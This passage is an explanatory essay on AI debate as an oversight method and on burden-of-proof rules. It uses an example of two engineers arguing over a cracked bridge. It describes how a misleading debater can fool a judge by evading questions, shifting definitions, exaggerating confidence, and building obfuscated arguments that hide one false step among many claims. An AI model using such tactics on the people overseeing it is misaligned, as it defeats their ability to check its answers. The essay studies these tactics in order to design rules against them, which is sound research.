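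Barnes and colleagues responded by allowing cross-examination, in which a debater can question several copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. Suppose Reyes has written that the crack is "stable". Holt asks each copy of Reyes whether a stable crack can grow by a millimetre a year. If the copies disagree, Holt can show the official their answers. If they agree, Reyes has committed to a meaning, and Holt can attack it. AI systems are easy to copy, and in a debate between humans, two people on the same team can play a similar role if they answer separately.

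Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help. In theory, it also extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class in which the evidence for an answer may be far too long to show the judge. A debater can ask separate copies of the opponent about particular lines of that evidence, and a lying opponent will have trouble keeping the answers consistent.

### When the honest debater has limited time

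Because real debaters have limited computing power, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed rules for doubly-efficient debate, which limit the work required of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than working out the answer once would take, however much the opponent uses.

For example, Holt can calculate the crack lengths once and compare the results with the figures in Reyes's table until they differ. Extra computing power doesn't help Reyes, because every table that ends with a false answer contains a line that breaks the rule. If the calculation has *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, but the number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T*.

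These rules cover problems where a person with enough time could check the whole argument, provided it isn't astronomically long. The steps can include human judgements as well as arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, so it predicts what people would say about each study. If its opponent challenges one of these predictions, people need to judge only that study. The rules also work when a debater proposes a solution and argues for it, but the limit on the honest debater's computation then excludes the work of finding the solution.

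People won't always agree about whether a flaw is clear. In a further version, the system predicts what proportion of people would say it is. If it predicts three quarters and the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the system wins if the result is close enough to its prediction.

Random events give a misleading debater another way to cheat. Suppose Reyes simulates two years of traffic in which 30 percent of days should be quiet. Any particular day might be quiet, so Reyes could make all 730 quiet without any single day looking wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem unsolved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved it by having each debater pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.85 and 0.40 give 0.25. The day is quiet if the result is 0.30 or less. As long as Holt picks at random, Reyes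 can't influence the result.

The guarantee for this version is weaker. The honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98 percent of the time. The guarantee also requires that small changes in people's judgements don't affect the final answer too much. If a change of one percentage point in every judgement can change the probability of the final answer by at most *K* points, the number of human judgements required grows with *K*².

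That number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the judge would need to judge the disputed step about 20 million times even if *K* were 1. A tighter proof would presumably require far fewer judgements.

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that one untrusted adviser, without an opponent, can convince a fast judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by answering questions that the judge chooses partly at random. But this method requires an exact mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for human judgement. In a debate, the judge can instead make the one judgement on which the two debaters disagree.

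In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. They show that a judge needs only one adviser if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small proportion of the judgements changed. Suppose Reyes reports on 1,000 welds, and the conclusion would change only if more than 5 percent of the reports were wrong. To mislead the official, Reyes would have to misreport more than 50 welds, and checking 60 at random would reveal at least one false report over 95 percent of the time. But if a single bad weld could bring down the bridge, Reyes would need to misreport only one, and 60 random checks would find it just 6 percent of the time, while Holt could point the official straight to it.

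Doubly-efficient debate still requires an argument short enough for the debaters to write out in steps that people can judge. Experienced engineers and AI systems may instead rely on shortcuts that an outsider can't check. If an argument uses 1,000 shortcuts, and each takes 1,000 simple steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps. To save work, the debaters could write out the justification only for the shortcut that the opponent disputes, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes. They would then need about 2,000 steps, but the opponent would have to know which shortcut was wrong.

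## What if nobody can find the flaw in a false argument?

A judge who checks only one step of a long argument depends on the honest debater to pick the step with the flaw. This was easy in the crack calculation, because anyone who redid the sums could see where Reyes's figures broke the rule. But in experiments with people debating physics questions, misleading debaters came up with false arguments that their opponents couldn't refute. Theorists have since looked for rules under which the honest debater can win without finding the flaw.

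### Debates about melting ice

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates at the AI company OpenAI, using questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer, another defended a worse one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

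Unrestricted argument fell well short of this, partly because misleading debaters evaded questions. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how the team changed the rules to block successive tricks. To prevent evasion, the team made each debater write a short list of claims and object to particular claims on the other's list. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

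Debaters could still shift their definitions. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. If the opponent denied that the iceberg displaced more water, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which does sink lower. If the opponent denied that water would spill, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together. The remedy was to cross-examine separate copies of the debater.

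A debater could also make several true claims that together suggested something false, leaving the opponent no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer was better, given the claims just made. The honest debater could then dispute the inference drawn from those claims.

Another trick was to steer every round back to the same pointless question, so that the debate never ended. Under a new rule, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose what to dispute next. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained that a debater who knows of a real mistake will recover these points on reaching it, while one who is bluffing will keep losing them.

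Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring system to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent, and the misleading debater says 99.99 percent. If the point goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the correct answer, the misleading debater will win it 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the correct answer. The misleading debater then gains ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.98), or 0.02 points, when the claim is true, but loses 5.3 points when it is false. On average, the misleading debater loses about 0.09 points by exaggerating.

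### One mistake in a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano found no rule that would stop what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong. A few of its steps are bad, but neither debater knows which ones.

Suppose Reyes argues in 1,000 steps that the bridge is safe, and exactly one step is wrong. Holt knows from a separate calculation that the bridge is unsafe, so the argument must contain a mistake, but Holt can't say where. If the official checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1 percent. An official who finds no mistake also learns almost nothing. A perfect argument would pass this test every time and Reyes's argument passes it 99 times in 100, so an official who began with even odds should now be 50.25 percent confident in Reyes.

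Reyes can build such an argument without knowing where the mistake is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the misleading debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the conclusion is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. Reyes might claim that the crack was already there when the bridge opened, which neither engineer can confirm, and that if it was there, the bridge is safe. At least one of these claims must be false, but Holt doesn't know how old the crack is, so he can't tell which to attack. Whichever Holt chooses, Reyes can support it with two more claims that depend on some other unknown fact.

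Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can spread a single error across many claims. Let *F* be the false conclusion, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be unrelated statements that each have a 50 percent chance of being true. The statement *A* ⇒ *F* means "if *A*, then *F*". It is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. The misleading debater first claims *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*, then splits each claim into two.

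| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| *B* ⇒ *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* and *C* are both true |
| (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds in total, one of 1,024 claims is false.

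To a judge, an honest argument can look much like a false one whose flaw nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a published number more than 600 digits long, can be divided into smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs a quick test which shows that it can, and gives a proof that the test works. The misleading debater picks some number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which would be able to find the factors, and no fast method of doing that is publicly known. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the misleading debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

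Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would fool a judge. The proof about the test is fairly short, so if nobody can find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Nobody would expect a debater to find the factors, so failing to find them means little.

Barnes and Christiano had more trouble separating honest from dishonest arguments in physics. As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments were less than half written out and already had about 30 claims each. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

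The experimental evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that debaters can always build such arguments. They had written some and, after looking them over, concluded that a debater could get good at writing them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Obfuscation was also less clearly useful in unrestricted debates, where misleading debaters had easier tricks.

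### What experts can't lay out step by step

An expert may sense that an argument is suspicious without being able to find the mistake. Barnes gives the example of a physicist who has learned from many problems that reasoning about energy is usually simpler than adding up forces. An argument that takes the harder route for no clear reason will seem suspicious to the physicist, who will find it difficult to prove this pattern to a judge. The physicist could claim that the energy method worked better on both the first half and the second half of the problems they have solved, and invite the opponent to dispute either half. But neither debater will remember the problems well enough to settle the dispute.

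Barnes and Christiano think this is common. Experts often have good reason to be 90 percent confident of something even when they could not, in a reasonable time, justify that confidence with a written argument that a layperson could check at every step. Holt may have inspected hundreds of cracked girders and recognised this one as dangerous within a minute. To convince the official, Holt has to replace that judgement with a long chain of simple steps, which may not resemble the reasoning that convinced Holt. If the chain contained a mistake, Holt might be no better at finding it than at finding the mistake in Reyes's argument.

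This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano think that if debaters lack the unlimited computing power assumed in the step-checking proofs, a judge can essentially trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to search completely, or robust enough to hold up unless they contain many flaws.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to get around this by testing whether the misleading debater can do what they claim. In the example about factors, the honest debater could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of the opponent whether the result has a factor in a certain range. The honest debater, who chose the primes, knows the answer. If the copy claims to know it too but gets it wrong, the judge learns that the opponent can't do what the argument requires.

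This works only if the honest debater can make up new questions that have known answers and look just like the real ones. Nobody knows how to do this for some problems, such as proof-of-work puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver gets a random string of characters and must find a second string such that running both through a scrambling function gives a result that passes a test. Finding even one pair of strings that passes is hard, so the honest debater can't easily make up such a puzzle with a known answer.

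### Putting odds on every claim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate (2025) so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The debaters have different jobs. The prover answers the question and argues for the answer, while the estimator only says how likely each claim is to be true. If Reyes is the prover and Holt the estimator, the debate goes like this:

1. Reyes says that the bridge is safe, and Holt gives a probability that it is.
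2. Reyes breaks the claim down into a few sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Holt gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Reyes picks a sub-claim and says whether Holt's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. Reyes breaks that sub-claim down further, and Holt gives probabilities for the new parts. These imply a new probability for the sub-claim. Reyes gains points if it differs from Holt's earlier figure in the direction Reyes predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
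6. They repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can assess. The judge's answer then takes the place of Holt's new figures.

Reyes also gets a small bonus at the start, which is larger on average if Holt's first probability favours Reyes's answer. Holt loses whatever Reyes gains.

Suppose Reyes offers ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the bridge to be safe. One is false, and neither engineer knows which. Holt says that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 percent chance of being the one. Holt's claim implies that the bridge is unsafe, even though it gives each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose Reyes then says that 90 percent is too low for one of the sub-claims, which the judge can assess directly. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true and Reyes gains 0.1 points, but one time in ten it is false and Reyes loses 0.9, so the average gain is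 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90 percent is too high would also gain nothing on average.

An honest prover who knows the truth of every sub-claim can do better. If the bridge is safe and Holt says otherwise, Reyes can keep picking the figure that is furthest from the truth. Eventually, either Holt or the judge will give figures that contradict an earlier one. Points in later rounds are worth more, so what Reyes gains from the contradiction will outweigh any earlier losses.

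But a misleading estimator can also spread small doubts across many sub-claims. Suppose the bridge is safe and the argument for its safety depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. Holt says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Holt therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but together the estimates imply that the bridge is unsafe. Reyes can gain very little by exposing such small errors.

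Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim is given a chance of error of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. The argument with 100 necessary sub-claims has a ρ of 100, so a 1 percent doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. In another of their examples, a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. The ρ of this argument is only 4, so a 1 percent doubt about each study can create at most a 4 percent doubt about the drug. The definition dates from July 2026, when they corrected an error in an earlier version that had affected their main theorem.

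If the debate has *d* levels of sub-claims, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a score of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(*d*+1). Against a good estimator, any prover's average score is at most

(share of questions answered correctly) ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. A prover who answers only 80 percent of questions correctly can therefore expect at most about 80 percent of the honest score. This limit holds even if the prover uses obfuscated arguments. Without stability, the guarantee against false answers remains, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a true one.

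The guarantee is about averages over many questions, so it suits training AI systems better than making a single decision about a bridge. It also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then finds a good response to it (a Stackelberg game). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good response exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover's strategy, if each round has few sub-claims. (Each extra sub-claim multiplies their bound on this computation by more than eight.) But their method of constructing the response uses the true answers, so nobody can use it in practice, and training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

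### Arguments that are too sensitive

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed simpler rules for the same kinds of question. The prover breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The challenger can then either pick a sub-claim to contest, in which case the debate continues with that sub-claim, or show that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that too small a set of errors could overturn its conclusion. If the challenger shows this, the prover loses immediately.

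In the main example, both debaters agree that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the prover says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support the claim. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 are, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a falsehood, without knowing where any of the falsehoods are.

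Now suppose the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers meet the condition. A single error would overturn the majority. A random pick might have only a 2 percent chance of finding it, and the challenger would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the new rules, the challenger can win by pointing this out.

Sub-claims don't always matter equally, so Li and colleagues use a more general measure called fractional block sensitivity. The challenger gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight the sub-claims can have under this rule. With 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If the challenger picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. This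 measure is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

Debate reduces the number of judgements even more when arguments have several levels. Suppose each claim depends on 99 sub-claims, each of those depends on another 99, and so on for five levels. Checking everything at the bottom would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion. If the sensitivity is never more than 4, a debate that follows one path downward has at least a 1 in 4⁵ chance of catching a false answer, or about 1 in 1,000. About 3,000 debates would catch it with 95 percent probability, and the judge would assess only one claim in each.

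If the judge never makes mistakes, an honest prover with a suitable argument wins every one of these debates, so a single loss is enough to expose a false answer. But if the judge wrongly rejected one true claim in 1,000, an honest prover would lose about as often as the misleading prover who is hardest to catch.

Honesty is a dominant strategy under these rules, so a prover with a suitable argument can't do better by lying, whatever the challenger does. An honest challenger doesn't need to know how a misleading prover behaves. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, but it requires the prover to know the right answer to every sub-claim and both debaters to agree at the start on how the sub-claims combine.

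Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that debaters and judges can ask what a person would say about a claim but can't use any knowledge of how the person decides. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there are *d* levels, and all the questions at the bottom are different, then being wrong with a probability of at most ε takes at least

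(1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d*

such questions. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, a 95 percent chance of being right takes at least 922 questions. If the argument needs all 99 sub-claims at every level, it takes more than 8.5 billion. The count includes the questions the challenger has to consider as well as those that go to the judge, so having the challenger do the searching doesn't avoid the limit.

This rules out any set of rules that would let people check highly sensitive arguments with little effort in general. This limit doesn't apply if Holt can recognise the bad step from experience. Li and colleagues suggest that future rules might use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. They think it implausible that anyone could adapt Shamir's method for checking a single adviser to human judgement.

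### True claims that remain out of reach

Some true claims have no robust argument. A mathematical proof usually needs every step, so a correct proof of 1,000 steps can have a sensitivity of 1,000. There is also no robust argument that a narrow majority of papers support a claim, even if all 50 papers really do support it. Chen and colleagues cite a similar limit that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved for a judge with only one adviser. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

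Sometimes only one side of a question is too hard to check. Suppose the bridge is safe only if all 1,000 of its welds are sound. Reyes's claim that it is safe has a sensitivity of 1,000, because any one bad weld would make it false. If Holt says the bridge is unsafe because weld 412 has cracked, that claim has a sensitivity of 1, and the official can settle it by having someone look at that weld.

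Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both defend rejecting sensitive arguments that rely on imprecise human judgements. If an argument needs 1,000 such judgements and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37 percent. The defence is weaker for mathematics, where each step can be certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to a proof-checking program such as Lean and debate only the rest.

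Redundancy can make other claims easier to defend. If the bridge would stay up with any 50 of its welds broken, as in the earlier example of spot checks, the claim that it is safe would have a sensitivity of about 20 instead of 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest adding similar redundancy to human judgements by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless inspector, but it doesn't help if the bridge has one bad weld and needs all 1,000.

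If all the welds are sound and the bridge needs every one of them, Reyes is right but still loses under either set of rules. Whether the official should then close the bridge depends on which engineer has the burden of proof.

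## Who should bear the burden of proof?

By Friday evening, the official may have heard every argument and still not know whether the bridge is safe. The bridge will still be either open or closed on Saturday, and the burden of proof determines which engineer gets the outcome they wanted without having proved their case.

### Three rules under one name

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) borrows an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, B wins even without making an argument. Wigmore called A's position the risk of nonpersuasion. Lawyers also call it the burden of persuasion, and it stays with A throughout the dispute.

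The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the dispute to be worth hearing. A side that fails can lose before a jury considers the case. Allen (1994), in *How Presumptions Should Be Allocated*, explains that this burden depends on how much persuading the party will have to do. A party has produced enough if a reasonable person could find in its favour under the applicable standard of proof, which is how probable the claim must be. American courts usually require more than 50 percent in civil cases and a much higher, unstated figure in criminal ones.

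Hay and Spier (1997) show in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a high standard of proof doesn't settle who must produce evidence. Suppose both engineers have a genuine recording that proves whether the crack is growing, both know what is on it, and both expect the official to close the bridge if nobody plays it. Reyes would play any recording that showed a stable crack, so if nobody plays it, the official can conclude that the crack is growing, whether the standard of proof is 1 percent or 99 percent.

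### What stands and who asserts

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote on rhetoric, placed the burden on whoever disputes what already stands. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* quotes him defining a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground" that holds until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, rather than as a "preponderance of probability". People who have the presumption can simply point out that the other side has proved nothing. If they offer weak arguments of their own instead, they are like an army that could easily defend its fort but marches out and loses in the open field, a comparison of Whately's that Walton (1988) repeats in *Burden of Proof*.

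The bridge has carried traffic for years, so the burden of proof seems to fall on Holt. But Holt could reply that engineers normally keep traffic off a cracked girder until someone clears it, which would put the burden on Reyes. Both are reasonable descriptions of the status quo.

Walton puts the burden on whoever makes a contentious claim. In his example, a politician asks why the government is making "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks, and a minister answers that the government is doing its best. The minister should have asked the questioner to justify the description. This works well for isolated accusations, but Reyes and Holt both make contentious claims, so it puts the burden on both. Either could also escape the burden by rewording. Holt could stop saying that the bridge is unsafe and say only that Reyes hasn't shown it to be safe, and Reyes could do the same in reverse.

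Another of Walton's examples suggests a better reason for placing the burden of proof on one side. Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. Nobody has claimed that it is, and he has no evidence that it is. He should still treat it as loaded, because mistaking a loaded gun for an unloaded one would be much worse than the reverse.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that the bridge is safe. Let *C*₁ be the cost of wrongly accepting the claim that it is safe, and *C*₂ the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If the official accepts the claim, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, because the decision is a mistake only if the bridge is unsafe. If the official rejects it, the expected cost is *p* × *C*₂. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C*₁ is less than *p* × *C*₂, which is the same as

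*p* > *C*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

Suppose that leaving an unsafe bridge open does 9 units of harm and closing a safe one does 1. The official should then accept that the bridge is safe only if the probability that it is safe is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 percent. At 85 percent, the official should close the bridge even though it is very probably safe, because leaving it open has an expected harm of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, while closing it has an expected harm of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85.

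Rewording the claim no longer helps either engineer. If the official asks whether the bridge is *un*safe, the two costs swap and the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. An official who thinks the bridge is 85 percent likely to be safe also thinks it is 15 percent likely to be unsafe, and closes it under either wording.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court needs a 90 percent probability of guilt to convict, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it needs 50 percent. Fuller versions also count the benefits of correct decisions. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, ties how bad a wrongful conviction is to the length of the sentence. He supposes, for illustration, that a wrongful conviction is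 as bad as one wrongful acquittal for every three years in prison. A 30-year sentence for murder then makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. A four-year sentence would give a threshold of only about 57 percent. But in actual courts, according to Ross in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, the same standard applies to war crimes and petty theft.

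How many mistakes of each kind the official makes depends on the cases that come up as well as on the threshold, so an official with a 90 percent threshold won't necessarily wrongly close nine bridges for each one wrongly left open. If 100 bridges each have a 95 percent chance of being safe, the official leaves them all open, and about five of those decisions will be wrong. If each has an 85 percent chance, the official closes them all, and about 85 of the closures will be wrong.

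### When the rule changes what people do

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that the usual standards take people's behaviour as given. Courts exist largely to influence what people do before anyone sues them. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for harmful. Kaplow argues that the best standard depends on how many acts of each kind a change in the standard would prevent, which has almost nothing to do with how likely a particular defendant is to be guilty. The error-cost rule accounts for how bad each mistake is, but it also ignores these effects on behaviour.

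In one of Kaplow's examples, the police give parking tickets at random, whether or not drivers have paid to park, and a court upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin. Nobody would pay, so the court would never punish an innocent driver, even though the system would be useless.

A stricter standard of proof can lead to more wrongful findings. Suppose 100 surgeons perform a risky operation carefully and a court wrongly blames 10 percent of them. If a stricter standard lowers that rate to 8 percent, and 200 surgeons are now willing to operate, the number wrongly blamed rises from 10 to 16.

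The objection is weaker for the bridge. Kaplow puts decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug, in a separate category, where weighing the harm from possible mistakes is close to the right approach. An examiner should be surer of someone who wants to drive lorries full of hazardous chemicals than of someone who wants to drive a car. The official's decision is mostly of this kind, but it could also affect how other people behave. Owners of other bridges might stop commissioning inspections if they expected any crack to lead to a closure.

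### Who could have proved it?

A court may also consider which side has access to the evidence. Allen's example is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that can require a defendant to explain an accident. It applies if such accidents don't normally happen without negligence, the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, and the plaintiff did nothing to bring it about. The doctrine dates from before courts could make each side hand over its evidence. Without it, injured people would have kept losing good cases because the defendant held the proof. If Reyes works for the company that owns the bridge and keeps its maintenance records, the same reasoning favours putting the burden on Reyes.

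Hay and Spier turn the cost of access into a formula. They assume that both sides know what the evidence shows and that whoever is right can prove it. The side with the burden then presents the evidence if it is favourable, and the other side never needs to present anything. To minimise the expected cost, Holt should have the burden if

(probability that the bridge is unsafe) × (Holt's cost of proving it)

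is less than

(probability that the bridge is safe) × (Reyes's cost of proving it).

Suppose the bridge has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Reyes would need 30 hours to prove that it is safe, and Holt would need 100 hours to prove that it isn't. With the burden on Reyes, the expected work is 0.9 × 30 = 27 hours. With the burden on Holt, it is 0.1 × 100 = 10 hours. The official reaches the right decision either way, so Holt should have the burden because the expected work is lower. Proof would take Holt more than three times as long, but Holt would rarely have anything to prove.

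That changes when the engineer who is right may have no proof, as in Shin's model of arbitration. Shin found that the arbitrator can follow a simple rule based on a single probability distribution over the possible answers. That distribution depends on how well informed each side is likely to be, so what the arbitrator should do depends on this too.

In the earlier example of engineers who hide unfavourable tests, suppose again that the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that Reyes has a 60 percent chance of having seen a decisive test and Holt a 90 percent chance. If the bridge is safe, only Reyes would show the test, so there is a 40 percent chance that neither engineer shows it. If the bridge is unsafe, only Holt would show it, so that chance is 10 percent. When neither shows a test, the bridge is therefore four times as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the official should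 be 80 percent confident that it is safe. The better-informed engineer's silence is stronger evidence, which is a reason to give that engineer the burden of proof.

But 80 percent is below the 90 percent that the costs of 9 and 1 require, so the official should close the bridge. For silence to justify opening it, Holt would need about a 96 percent chance of having seen the test. Access to evidence and the cost of mistakes can favor opposite sides, but an official who can estimate both can include them in the same calculation. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) considers this use of the burden valuable enough to make a contest between two parties better than an arbitrator's own investigation, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

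The burden of proof can also affect what a court can infer from silence. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) considers a patient who has only basic evidence against a doctor, while the doctor is likely to have more. If the court treats the basic evidence as enough unless the doctor answers it, a careful doctor with good records will produce them, so a doctor who stays silent probably has none that help. If the court treats the basic evidence as too weak, no doctor needs to answer, so the court learns nothing from silence. Once everybody expects either policy, the court has reason to follow it. When the first policy gives doctors better reasons to be careful, a rule that puts the burden on the doctor ensures that courts follow that policy. Judges can achieve the same result by announcing during the hearing how they will rule if they hear nothing more. The official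 could do this on Thursday by telling Reyes that the inspection reports are enough to close the bridge unless somebody explains them.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, the contest influences that conduct most if the other party has the burden of proof. That would put the burden on the patient instead of the doctor. The finding matters less for Reyes and Holt, who are arguing about a girder, not their own conduct.

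### Arguments that nobody can resolve

Now suppose Reyes gives the official another 1,000-step argument that the bridge is safe, and Holt again can't find a mistake in it. The official can't tell whether it is sound or an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion.

If an unresolved argument counts in favour of the person who made it, misleading debaters can win by making their arguments complicated enough. If it counts against that person, an honest debater loses whenever the truth has no simple proof. Deciding at random doesn't help, because an official who accepts a random 70 percent of unresolved arguments will accept 70 percent of the true ones and reject only 30 percent of the false ones. Whatever figure the official chooses, these two shares will add up to 100 percent. No allocation of the burden can be right for both true and false arguments unless the official has some way to tell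 them apart.

The official can still choose the less harmful mistake. The table shows the total harm from treating 100 unresolved arguments for safety the same way, if wrongly accepting one causes 9 units of harm and wrongly rejecting one causes 1.

| Arguments with true conclusions | Cost of accepting all | Cost of rejecting all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 360 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 95 | 45 | 95 |

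The official should accept them only if more than 90 percent have true conclusions, as the error-cost rule implies.

Kaplow's point about behaviour is a much bigger problem here than it was for the bridge alone. Suppose 95 of the 100 arguments have true conclusions, and the official announces that unresolved arguments will win. Misleading debaters then have a reason to produce unresolved arguments. The policy looks best for the original 100, but if these debaters add 60 false ones, the official will accept 65 false conclusions, for a loss of 585, when rejecting everything would have lost 95.

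Debaters also adapt to the opposite policy, under which unresolved arguments lose, and sometimes that helps. An honest engineer who knows the policy will look for a simpler proof or commission another test. But some true claims have no robust argument. For example, if a bridge needs every one of its 1,000 welds, an argument that it is safe fails if it is wrong about any one of them.

Rejecting an argument for safety also doesn't prove that the bridge is unsafe. Holt may have a 1,000-step argument for closing it that is just as hard to follow. If the official rejects both, the decision depends on what the official would believe without them and on how much harm each mistake would do. If the official automatically sided with the opponent of any unresolved argument, that would just favor whichever engineer spoke second.

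### Information that would help

An official could escape the dilemma by finding out how good Holt is at detecting mistakes. Somebody could take sound arguments of the same length, insert one false step in each, and give them to Holt. If Holt finds the planted mistake with probability *s* and never reports one that isn't there, then failing to find a mistake in Reyes's argument multiplies the odds that it is sound by

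1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

If Holt catches half the planted mistakes, even odds become 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If Holt catches 80 percent, they become 5 to 1, or 83 percent. To reach the 90 percent standard from even odds, Holt would have to catch about 89 percent of the mistakes.

Walton makes a similar point about arguments from ignorance, which treat a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it. These arguments can be reasonable, though logic textbooks often list them as fallacies. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no sign that Bob is a Soviet spy, we can conclude, at least provisionally, that he isn't one. The more thorough the search, the stronger that conclusion is, and an investigator who made only one phone call would have almost no basis for it.

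Planted mistakes may be easier to find than mistakes in an argument designed to be impenetrable. Holt might catch 90 percent of the planted mistakes and almost none of the others, and the test would then give the official far too much confidence in Reyes. The test would be better if skilled people tried to write misleading arguments for it. The official would also want to know how often unresolved arguments in earlier disputes turned out to be true, and whether the debaters knew at the time how the judge would treat such arguments.

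### "You cannot prove that I am wrong"

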